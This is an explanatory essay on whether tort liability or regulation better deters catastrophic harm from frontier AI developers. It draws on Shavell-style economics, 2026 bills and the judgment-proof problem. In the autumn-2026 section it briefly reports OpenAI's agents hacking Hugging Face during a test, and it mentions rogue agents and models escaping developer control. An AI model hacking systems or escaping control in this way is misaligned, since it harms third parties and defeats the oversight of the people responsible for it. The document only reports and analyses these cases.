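# Liability or Regulation: Which Better Deters Catastrophic Harm from Advanced AI?

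## What legal tools can make AI developers guard against catastrophe?

Liability and regulation are the two main legal tools for getting companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent disasters. Liability requires them to pay for harm after it has happened. Regulation imposes duties beforehand, such as testing a system before its release, and a public body enforces them. Legislatures have long combined the two for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, but the balance for AI is still unsettled.

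Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties, or damage of about a billion dollars or more. Deterrence is the effect of expected legal consequences on how carefully a developer works and how much risky activity it takes on. Law also has other purposes, such as compensation, but payment can't restore the dead, so deterrence is the law's main purpose when the harm is catastrophic.

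### Why a developer may take too little care

Suppose a frontier developer releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws. An attacker uses it to break into the control systems of a regional power grid in winter, and the grid stays down for four days. People die as heating and medical equipment fail. Losses total $5 billion.

Before the release, the developer could have spent $20 million on testing the model's hacking ability for longer and monitoring accounts for signs of an attack. Suppose this would have cut the chance of such a blackout from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would then have fallen from $100 million to $50 million, so the spending would have been worthwhile for society as a whole. But the developer would have paid the whole $20 million, while most of the $50 million reduction in expected loss would have benefited households, hospitals and firms that may never have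 bought anything from it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. The developer would also lose customers and reputation in a blackout, but that private loss is likely to be a small part of $5 billion.

Liability makes the company that could have prevented a loss pay for it. A developer that expected to be held liable for the full $5 billion would save $50 million in expected damages by spending $20 million on the tests, so it would have a financial reason to run them. Regulation works more directly, with an agency ordering the tests and penalising a developer that skips them.

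### Lawsuits after the harm

Tort liability is a duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured. Victims enforce it through private lawsuits. Its several forms differ mainly in what a victim has to prove.

Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Victims of the blackout would have to show that the developer could have foreseen such an attack, that a reasonable developer would have run the longer tests, and that the tests would have prevented the harm. One common way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. The tests would have cost $20 million and prevented $50 million in expected harm, so the victims have a good argument. If the developer had run the tests and the attack had still succeeded, it would probably owe nothing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,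 the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Even if the victims won, the developer could owe much less than $5 billion, because negligence law compensates purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales, only in narrow circumstances.

Under strict liability, a developer whose model caused a blackout would have to pay for the damage, however thoroughly it had tested the model. Courts reserve this rule for a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developing frontier AI is one of these activities, comparing it to blasting and storing explosives. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington,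 told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful.

Products liability makes a product's makers and sellers liable for harm that its defects cause. It falls somewhere between the other two. The victims in the grid example would probably claim that the model's design was defective because it was sold without safeguards against this use. Some courts decide such claims by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to negligence. Others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers could expect, which is stricter.

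Products liability applies only if a model is a product rather than a service, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved that question for software. It also requires commercial sale or distribution, so it would probably not apply if the attacker had stolen the model from the developer's own servers, though a negligence claim over poor security still could. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, though a victim must still show a defect.

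### Statutes, safe harbours and rules set in advance

A legislature can settle these doubts itself by enacting statutory liability, which replaces or supplements the liability rules made by courts. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures, would make the developer in the grid case strictly liable for the blackout. The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to shift liability to the business that deployed the model. Victims could still bring negligence and product claims as well.

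A statute can also reduce liability through a safe harbour, which fully or partly protects a developer that meets stated conditions. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, included one when Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill protected a developer only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. On those terms, a developer that had been careless but not reckless about the longer tests, and had published its reports, would owe the blackout's victims nothing.

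Direct regulation imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs, and a public body enforces them. These duties can include testing, reporting, licensing, or submission to an agency's power to block a release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with foreign rules and identifies four recurring duties. Developers must write and update a safety framework, publish it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against catastrophic outcomes. Under such rules, a regulator could penalise a developer for skipping the assessment even if no one ever attacked the grid.

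These tools can be used together, since a company may owe both a fine for skipping a test and damages for the blackout that followed. But legislators can also give up one tool to get another. A safe harbour is an explicit trade of this kind. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state lawsuits, can be another if Congress pairs new federal duties with a bar on state claims.

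### How careful, and how much

Law can influence a developer's level of care and its level of activity. The level of care is the precautions the developer takes with each model, including how long it tests the model, how closely it monitors users, and how well it guards the model against theft. The level of activity is how many models it trains and how widely it releases them. A developer could take every sensible precaution and still impose a great deal of risk by releasing many dangerous models.

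In the grid case, a 1% chance of a $5 billion blackout remains after the developer has spent its $20 million, which amounts to $50 million in expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer pays none of that, so it will release the model if it expects a $30 million profit, even though the expected harm to others is larger. Strict liability would add the $50 million to its costs, so the developer would hold the model back or perhaps offer the hacking functions only to vetted customers.

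This calculation, which seems to favor strict liability, leaves out benefits to outsiders. The same model might help utilities find and repair flaws in their own systems. If these repairs are worth $100 million to people who pay the developer nothing, society should want the release, but strict liability would stop it. Ramakrishnan makes this a central argument for negligence, under which courts can consider a model's wider benefits. The strength of this argument depends on the size of those benefits, which nobody can measure well in advance for a new model.

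Regulators can target a developer's level of care or its level of activity. The four duties in the CSIS comparison mostly concern care, while a licence requirement or a power to block a release directly affects activity.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Laws aimed at catastrophe must distinguish it from ordinary harm, and the main proposals of 2026 set that threshold differently. In October, a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft's thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws.

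| Proposal | Deaths and injuries | Money | Other terms | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported draft | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | Risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | Government may ask a court to block the model |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | At least 100 deaths, or 500 people with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion in property damage | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts | Developer is strictly liable |
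| Illinois SB 3444 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in property damage | Use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also counts | Developer is protected if it meets the conditions |

Anthropic's draft and the Future of Life Institute's model bill differ more than their casualty figures suggest. A cyberattack that causes a blackout, kills 60 people and damages little property would exceed Anthropic's casualty threshold. It would fall below the institute's threshold of 100 deaths, but the model bill would still cover it because a power grid is critical infrastructure. If a model's bad medical advice killed 120 people one at a time over a year, the developer would be strictly liable under the institute's bill, which adds up deaths over any twelve months. Anthropic's draft would give the government no power to block that model,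 because the danger comes from none of the causes the draft lists.

The thresholds also work differently. Anthropic's applies to a forecast, so officials would have to persuade a judge that harm on this scale was imminent, while the institute's applies to actual losses. Lowering the threshold in a liability bill exposes developers to more claims, but lowering it in SB 3444, which creates a safe harbour, would protect them from more. Any fixed threshold creates awkward cases just short of it, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the example of a model that causes $999 million in damage and kills 49 people.

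### The dispute of autumn 2026

The choice between these tools became a national political question in the United States in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of development and asked the government to help make safety standards binding. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chairs a presidential council on science and technology, replied that the companies could simply slow down. Constantin recounts that Sacks accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and objected to any approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. He also thinks the danger is overstated, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech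 is safe*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument to a House committee on 15 September. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that he called the liability of AI's creators the best guarantee of safety and urged both houses not to exempt them. He also warned against regulatory capture, in which large companies bend rules to their own advantage. A week later, he said that the government would not take over responsibility from companies that "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test.

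Bessent conflated two requests when he accused the companies of asking for a liability exemption. In his essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, which would leave victims free to sue. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is much closer to what Bessent described.

A larger difficulty is that existing law may cover too little. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage by itself. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, and intent is hard to establish for software acting alone. If Ramakrishnan and Calo are right about current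 tort law, relying on existing liability means relying on negligence for most American claims.

Some members of Congress want to change the liability rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. With Representative Jay Obernolte, Trahan also sponsors the main regulatory proposal, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the Act stronger than Anthropic's draft.

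Four broad positions have formed. Bessent and Sacks put liability first, and would let developers choose their own precautions under the threat of having to pay for harm. Anthropic puts regulation first, at least in the framework that The Next Web described in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That framework combines the power to block deployments with civil penalties tied to a company's revenue. Supporters of safe harbours would protect developers from lawsuits in return for audited safety work. SB 3444 is a loose version of this bargain, since its reported conditions depend on published reports. Others want both liability and regulation. Marcus (2026) argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that the case for liability is not an argument against regulation, and Ramakrishnan would have courts develop negligence law while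 public bodies or neutral experts check developers' safety work in advance.

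## When does economic theory favour liability, and when regulation?

Economists who compare liability with regulation usually start from a simple model of accidents. A firm chooses how much to spend on precautions, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the remaining expected harm. At that point, the last dollar spent on precautions reduces expected harm by one dollar.

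### A firm that knows the risk and can pay for the harm

Suppose a new AI model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $50 billion if its developer takes no precautions. A $200 million programme of testing and monitoring would cut the chance to 1%, and extending the programme for another $500 million would cut it to 0.8%.

The programme is worth buying because it costs $200 million and reduces expected harm by $500 million, but the extension would cost another $500 million and reduce expected harm by only $100 million. The best level of care therefore leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe. This conclusion assumes what economists call risk neutrality, meaning that a 1% chance of losing $50 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. A society that dreads catastrophes might also buy the extension.

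| Spending on care | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost to society, and to the developer under strict liability | Cost to the developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 million | 1% | $500 million | $700 million | $200 million |
| $700 million | 0.8% | $400 million | $1.1 billion | $700 million |

Suppose the total cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest when a developer spends $200 million on precautions. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the precautions and any harm, so it spends that amount. Under negligence, suppose a court regards the same amount as reasonable care. A developer that spends less has to pay for the harm, while one that spends $200 million owes nothing. The developer therefore spends $200 million under this rule too, since spending more would give it no further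 protection in court. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Shavell (2005) traces this result to a 1973 paper by John Brown.

Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and how much care the developer took. If the court cannot observe a precaution, such as engineers reading their test results closely, it cannot make that precaution part of reasonable care. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to take that precaution.

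A fully informed regulator could get the same result by ordering the $200 million programme. The choice between liability and regulation therefore depends on how far real firms, courts and regulators fall short of these assumptions.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

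Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works well when the firm understands the danger and the ways to reduce it. A regulator that knows less will require some precautions that aren't worth their cost and miss others that are. But the regulator can also know more than the firm, for example when judging a risk takes medical or ecological expertise that firms lack.

Under liability, a firm has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Regulation avoids this weakness by requiring precautions directly, although the regulator still needs penalties that the firm takes seriously.

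The possibility of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability in a similar way. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to sue. If a lawsuit is certain to follow a catastrophe, the $200 million programme saves a developer under strict liability $500 million in expected damages. If the chance of a lawsuit is below 40%, the programme saves less than $200 million and the developer skips it. This possibility weakens negligence less. The developer would keep the programme until the chance fell below 20%, because reasonable care removes all of its $1 billion in expected damages rather than half.

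Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers are needed only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check on firms whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell notes that this advantage may be significant when harm is unlikely. It can disappear when an injury affects millions of people and courts have to measure each loss separately.

From these factors, Shavell concludes that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. He thinks American law, viewed broadly, already follows this division. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of a tree that might damage a neighbour's garage. The tree's owner knows more about the risk than an authority would, can usually pay for a garage, and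 can hardly hide whose tree it was. By contrast, a nuclear accident or a drug with harmful side effects can cause losses far beyond a company's assets.

### Why theorists recommend using both

Many dangerous industries face both liability and regulation, and Shavell's companion paper explains why the combination can be better than either alone. In its model, firms differ in how much harm they could cause. Each firm knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so it makes safer firms spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous firms spend too little.

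Liability adjusts to the danger each firm poses but is too weak overall. If a firm with assets y could cause harm h, and the chance of a lawsuit is q, the firm chooses its care as though the harm were q times h, or q times y when h exceeds y.

When firms face both regulation and liability, the regulatory standard guarantees a minimum level of care, and the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, which saves the safer firms some unnecessary expense. Shavell illustrates this with firms whose potential harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

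| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if only one is available | Best standard when both apply | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

When assets are $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, liability is too weak to make any firm take more care than the regulatory standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. Liability alone is best if victims always sue and firms can always pay. In cases between these two, using both is best.

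Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommend using liability and regulation together in some cases, but for a different reason. In their model, the firm can pay damages and cannot escape a lawsuit, but it doesn't know how much care a court will require under negligence.

Suppose the AI developer thinks there is a two-in-seven chance that a court will demand the full $700 million of precautions, and a five-in-seven chance that it will demand none. On average the court demands $200 million, which is the right amount. If the developer does nothing, it expects to pay two-sevenths of $1 billion in damages, or about $286 million. If it buys the programme, it spends $200 million and still expects to pay two-sevenths of $500 million in damages, for a total of about $343 million. Buying the extension too would bring the total to $700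 million, so the developer does nothing because that has the lowest expected cost.

In their 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues prove that a firm takes too little care when it is very unsure of the legal standard, and too much when it is only slightly unsure, because a little extra care then greatly improves its chance of winning in court. Their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was a new technology at the time. Frontier AI is similar, since courts have had few chances to say what reasonable care requires of its developers.

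When a firm takes too little care, a regulatory minimum helps by ruling out the most lenient verdicts. The firm then expects courts to demand more, so it raises its care above the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues therefore advise regulators to set the minimum below the best level of care. If a firm is already too careful, a minimum would make matters worse.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that both models depend on courts persistently making the same kind of error. Courts could correct for such an error. If half of all injurers escape liability, for example, courts could double the damages against the rest. Schmitz shows that when courts make this correction and all firms are equally wealthy, using liability and regulation together is never better than using whichever works better alone. He also points out that the regulator in the model of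 Kolstad and colleagues could order the best level of care, which would make liability unnecessary.

Schmitz argues for using liability and regulation together because injurers differ in wealth. A regulatory standard can control the poorer firms, which liability cannot deter, while liability makes the richer firms take more care than the standard requires. This argument suits frontier AI, where Google can pay far larger judgments than a recently founded competitor. The argument would no longer hold if regulators could set a separate standard for each firm according to its wealth, though Schmitz doubts that the law would allow this.

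*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both. Negligence liability alone can be inefficient when money cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury. But the analysis concerns victims who can change their own exposure to a danger, which bystanders would have little opportunity to do in an AI catastrophe.

### How the factors apply to frontier AI

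Two 2024 articles in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead. In May, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They would probably choose regulation if limited to one tool, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. In August, the law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should come first, with other tools covering what it misses.

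Van der Merwe and colleagues disagree with Weil most about who has the knowledge to control the risk, and whether legislators can fix the problem of harms too large for a developer to pay for. They are closer on the danger that developers will escape lawsuits, and neither gives much weight to administrative cost. They disagree partly because they assess different kinds of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues mainly discuss existing tort law, with some suggestions for reform, while Weil defends strict liability enacted by legislators, with larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

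#### Knowledge of the risk

Weil argues that developers understand their models better than any agency could. A regulator has to estimate both the risk and the cost of reducing it before anything has gone wrong, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. A jury decides after a failure, when it has more evidence. Weil adds that rules are good at spreading established safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones. This is a serious limitation for AI because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Liability gives developers a reason to keep looking for new safety practices if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

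Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that regulators will know less than developers, and see an advantage in letting courts judge each case on its facts. But they doubt that judges and juries have the technical expertise to decide what reasonable care requires. The experts who could advise them often have close professional and social ties to the companies. Strict liability, which Weil prefers, avoids much of this problem because the court no longer has to assess the developer's care, though it still has to decide whether an AI system caused the injury.

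A more difficult problem for Weil is that developers may misjudge how dangerous their own models are. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose the developer in the $50 billion example wrongly believes that the programme would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would expect to save only $50 million in damages, so it would refuse to spend $200 million on the programme even if it were certain that victims would sue.

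Shavell covers this possibility in an extension of his model, in which the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. Regulation becomes more attractive when firms underestimate the danger. But an AI regulator may have no better estimate than the developers do. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has to approve the risk.

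*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving AI models in roughly the way that American regulators certify aircraft, which would make developers share what they know. A developer would need permission before training a very large model and would have to pass agreed experiments before releasing it. Because there are few such models, a regulator could set requirements for each one. That would reduce the main weakness of regulation in Shavell's model, where one standard has to fit everyone. But the proposal lists creating reliable experiments as a major challenge.

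Weil is probably right that developers know more than regulators about familiar harms. A developer with millions of users can learn a great deal about common failures and fix them more cheaply than a regulator could. It can't learn from experience about a catastrophe that has never happened, so its advantage over a well-staffed regulator is smaller in that case.

#### Ability to pay

Both articles accept that existing tort law gives developers too little reason to prevent harms larger than they could pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues treat this as an obvious reason to add regulation. Weil thinks punitive damages after smaller accidents could make up for damages that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. He concedes that this would fail if developers could be confident that no smaller accident would happen before a catastrophe.

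#### Escaping a lawsuit

A victim has to trace an injury to a model and then to something its developer did. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login details. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if the victim knows, the developer may be only one of several companies that modified the model or supplied it to the thief. Courts also struggle with harms such as election interference, which may cause no physical injury or damage to property.

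Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace than harm from climate change, where nobody can connect a particular flood to a particular factory, so he thinks liability suits AI better than a tax on risk. But he agrees that liability cannot address some harms. If a company publishes a model that helps foreign competitors catch up, and this pressure leads another developer to release an unsafe system, victims could not plausibly hold the first company liable. For this reason, Weil suggests that open models may need direct regulation. He also acknowledges that a developer in another country may be able to ignore an American judgment.

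A catastrophe is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a smaller harm, because investigators would work hard to find its cause and lawyers could seek billions of dollars in damages. The stolen login example is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the law for ordinary crime than for catastrophe. Investigators could still fail to trace the cause if an attacker used several models or destroyed the records.

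#### Administrative cost

Weil expects strict liability to be easier for courts to apply than negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more concerned about delay, because a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most viable claims settle before then, so courts have few opportunities to clarify the law. Weil replies that legislators could settle the rules in advance, since developers change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay.

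The running cost of regulation matters less here than in most industries. In the $50 billion example, the testing programme has a net benefit to society of $300 million, so supervision would be worthwhile if it cost less than that and the developer would otherwise have skipped the programme. The cost of delaying useful models could be much larger and is harder to estimate.

A related dispute falls outside Shavell's four factors. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that strict liability does not account for a model's benefits to outsiders. Weil would have the government pay for those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still charge developers for the harm. This is better in principle, but officials would have to identify the benefits and fund them adequately. Weil criticises regulation for placing a similar demand on officials.

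#### What the authors have said since

Weil (2025) still favours liability, which he calls the "backbone" of effective AI governance in *The Case for AI Liability*. He adds that legislators have to agree on roughly how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, and experts are deeply divided. Liability needs no such agreement, he argues, because what a company pays depends on the harm that actually occurs. This argument works for harms that developers can pay for. For larger harms, his plan requires a jury to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, which would bring the same disagreement into court.

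Ramakrishnan has become more critical of tort law. In 2024, he and his co-authors warned that fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating or documenting their models' dangers, and suggested that legislators could correct this. By June 2026, he was calling tort liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects, and he now considers robust regulation urgent. He wrote the 2026 article alone, so it does not show whether van der Merwe and Anderljung have also become more critical.

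## What happens to deterrence when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay?

A company can't lose more than it has. A $50 billion judgment would bankrupt a developer with $5 billion, but so would a $6 billion judgment. A person or company with too few assets to pay the damages it may owe is called judgment-proof.

Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the injurer can pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Such a person may take too little care, and may also take on dangerous activities that aren't worth their risk. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the most the utility can lose is $100 million.

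### How much a developer must have at stake

In the earlier example, a $200 million testing programme cut the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, so the benefit to society exceeded the cost. Whether the developer pays for the programme depends on how much the developer has to lose.

Under strict liability, a developer with less than $50 billion loses everything if the catastrophe happens. The programme reduces its expected loss from 2% of its assets to 1%, and this saving covers the $200 million cost only if the developer has at least $20 billion.

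Under negligence, the programme saves the full 2%, because reasonable care removes all liability. Assets of $10 billion are then enough.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $200 million programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under neither rule |
| $15 billion | $150 million | $300 million | Only under negligence |
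| $30 billion | $300 million | $600 million | Under both |
| $50 billion or more | $500 million | $1 billion | Under both |

Limited assets also make strict liability less effective at discouraging risky activity. A model that benefits only its developer should be released only if it would earn at least $700 million, enough to cover the programme and the remaining risk. But under strict liability, a developer with $15 billion would skip the programme, expect to lose $300 million, and release the model if it would earn more than that. Under negligence, the developer would buy the programme and release the model if it would earn more than $200 million.

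Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money. One reason is that a company can't lose in court what it has already spent on safety. The effect is small in this example, lowering the threshold under strict liability from $20 billion to $19.8 billion and leaving the threshold under negligence at $10 billion.

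### How mistakes in court weaken negligence

The advantage of negligence depends on how well courts can tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose courts excuse a quarter of careless developers and hold a quarter of careful ones liable. A careless developer then expects to lose 1.5% of its assets and a careful one 0.25%. The programme saves only the difference, 1.25% of assets, so a developer will buy it only if it has at least $16 billion in assets. If courts make each mistake a third of the time, that threshold rises to $20 billion and negligence loses its advantage over strict liability. If they make mistakes more often than that, strict liability works better.

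Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence is the better rule for companies at risk of insolvency, but he accepts that court errors and litigation costs leave a severe problem. He also argues that the rule affects how companies make decisions. Under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell its managers that following the best safety practices will give them some protection from ruin, which the lawyer can't say under strict liability.

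One of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how little negligence can achieve when the harm far exceeds a developer's assets. A developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Spending $10 million on safety cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and $200 million to 0.1%. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the two more expensive options.

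But suppose a court would require the $200 million option. A developer that spent only $10 million would face a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, so its total expected cost would be $60 million. It would rather be negligent than spend $200 million. If the court required only the $50 million option, the developer would comply, but spending another $150 million would have reduced expected harm by a further $800 million.

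### Real companies and plausible losses

The largest frontier developers have far more than $20 billion to lose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars, and investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions at least. The threat of paying for a $50 billion catastrophe should therefore be a substantial deterrent for them.

Victims might collect much less than these valuations suggest. Much of a young AI company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could destroy that value before any court reached a judgment. The owners would bear that loss, so they have some reason to be careful even if nobody sues.

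Plausible losses can also be much larger than $50 billion. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, 5,000 deaths would create $50 billion in claims, and a pandemic that killed a million people would create $10 trillion. Cutting the chance of such a pandemic from 2% to 1% would be worth $100 billion to society. A developer with $500 billion to lose would spend at most $5 billion on that reduction under strict liability, or $10 billion under negligence.

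Strict liability gives a developer no reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The developer loses everything in either disaster, so it will choose the more dangerous release if that is more profitable.

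If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to bring or hear a lawsuit, so even a developer with unlimited assets would expect to pay nothing. Its executives would still have a reason to avoid the disaster, because they and their families would die too. But that reason doesn't come from liability, and it doesn't make them bear the loss of billions of other lives.

### A company that already faces ruin

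Liability can also make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a disaster and is waiting for a judgment it can't afford. It may "gamble for resurrection" by taking on riskier work that could earn enough to save it.

Suppose the developer has $15 billion and expects to owe $40 billion. If it works cautiously, its owners will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 10% chance of earning $60 billion, which would leave the owners with $35 billion after it paid the victims. A second disaster would not leave them worse off, because they already expect to lose everything.

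Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule may reduce this temptation, because the developer has some chance of winning the first case and further recklessness might turn the jury against it. But he expects any form of liability to create some temptation to gamble. The prospect of a government bailout wouldn't fully remove that temptation, since executives could still lose money, status and influence if their company failed.

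### Developers and executives who don't feel the threat

Wealth doesn't make a developer careful if it underestimates the danger, like the one in the earlier example that put the risk at a tenth of its true level. A negligence rule doesn't either, because that developer would expect to lose only $100 million by being careless, half the cost of the programme. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence among the problems of the frontier AI industry, which is young and has many start-ups funded by venture capital. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance.

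Other developers may believe in the danger but care less about a lawsuit. A start-up that sees a 50% chance of going out of business before any judgment has half as much reason to fear one, so under strict liability it would need $40 billion at stake, rather than $20 billion, before it bought the programme. Trout describes competition among AI developers as an "existential race" for market share, and a company that expects to fail if it falls behind may see delay as the greater danger.

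Executives can lose even less than their companies. They usually keep the salaries and bonuses they have already received, and stock options let them share in gains but not in losses. An option to buy a share for $100 is worth $50 if the share rises to $150. It is worth nothing whether the share falls to $90 or the company goes bankrupt. An executive paid mainly in options may therefore accept a risk of bankruptcy that a long-term shareholder would reject.

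### Evidence from oil wells, factories and hazardous work

Studies of other industries show that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. From March 2002, each company renewing its annual licence had to provide a bond, a financial guarantee backed by an insurer or other outside party. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when the requirement began to apply to them.

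Boomhower found that the share of companies leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the first year. Among established companies in the smallest fifth, 28% left that year, up from about 17% the year before. Among those in the largest fifth, the share stayed at about 7%.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned without proper sealing, per lease held by departing companies | Down 65% |
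| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells), per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down about 5% |

The bond made bankruptcy less useful for escaping clean-up costs. If small companies had already expected to pay those costs in full, the bond should have changed little. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. Part of the improvement came from small companies with the worst records leaving, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because they cover the whole state and can't be matched reliably to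 individual companies.

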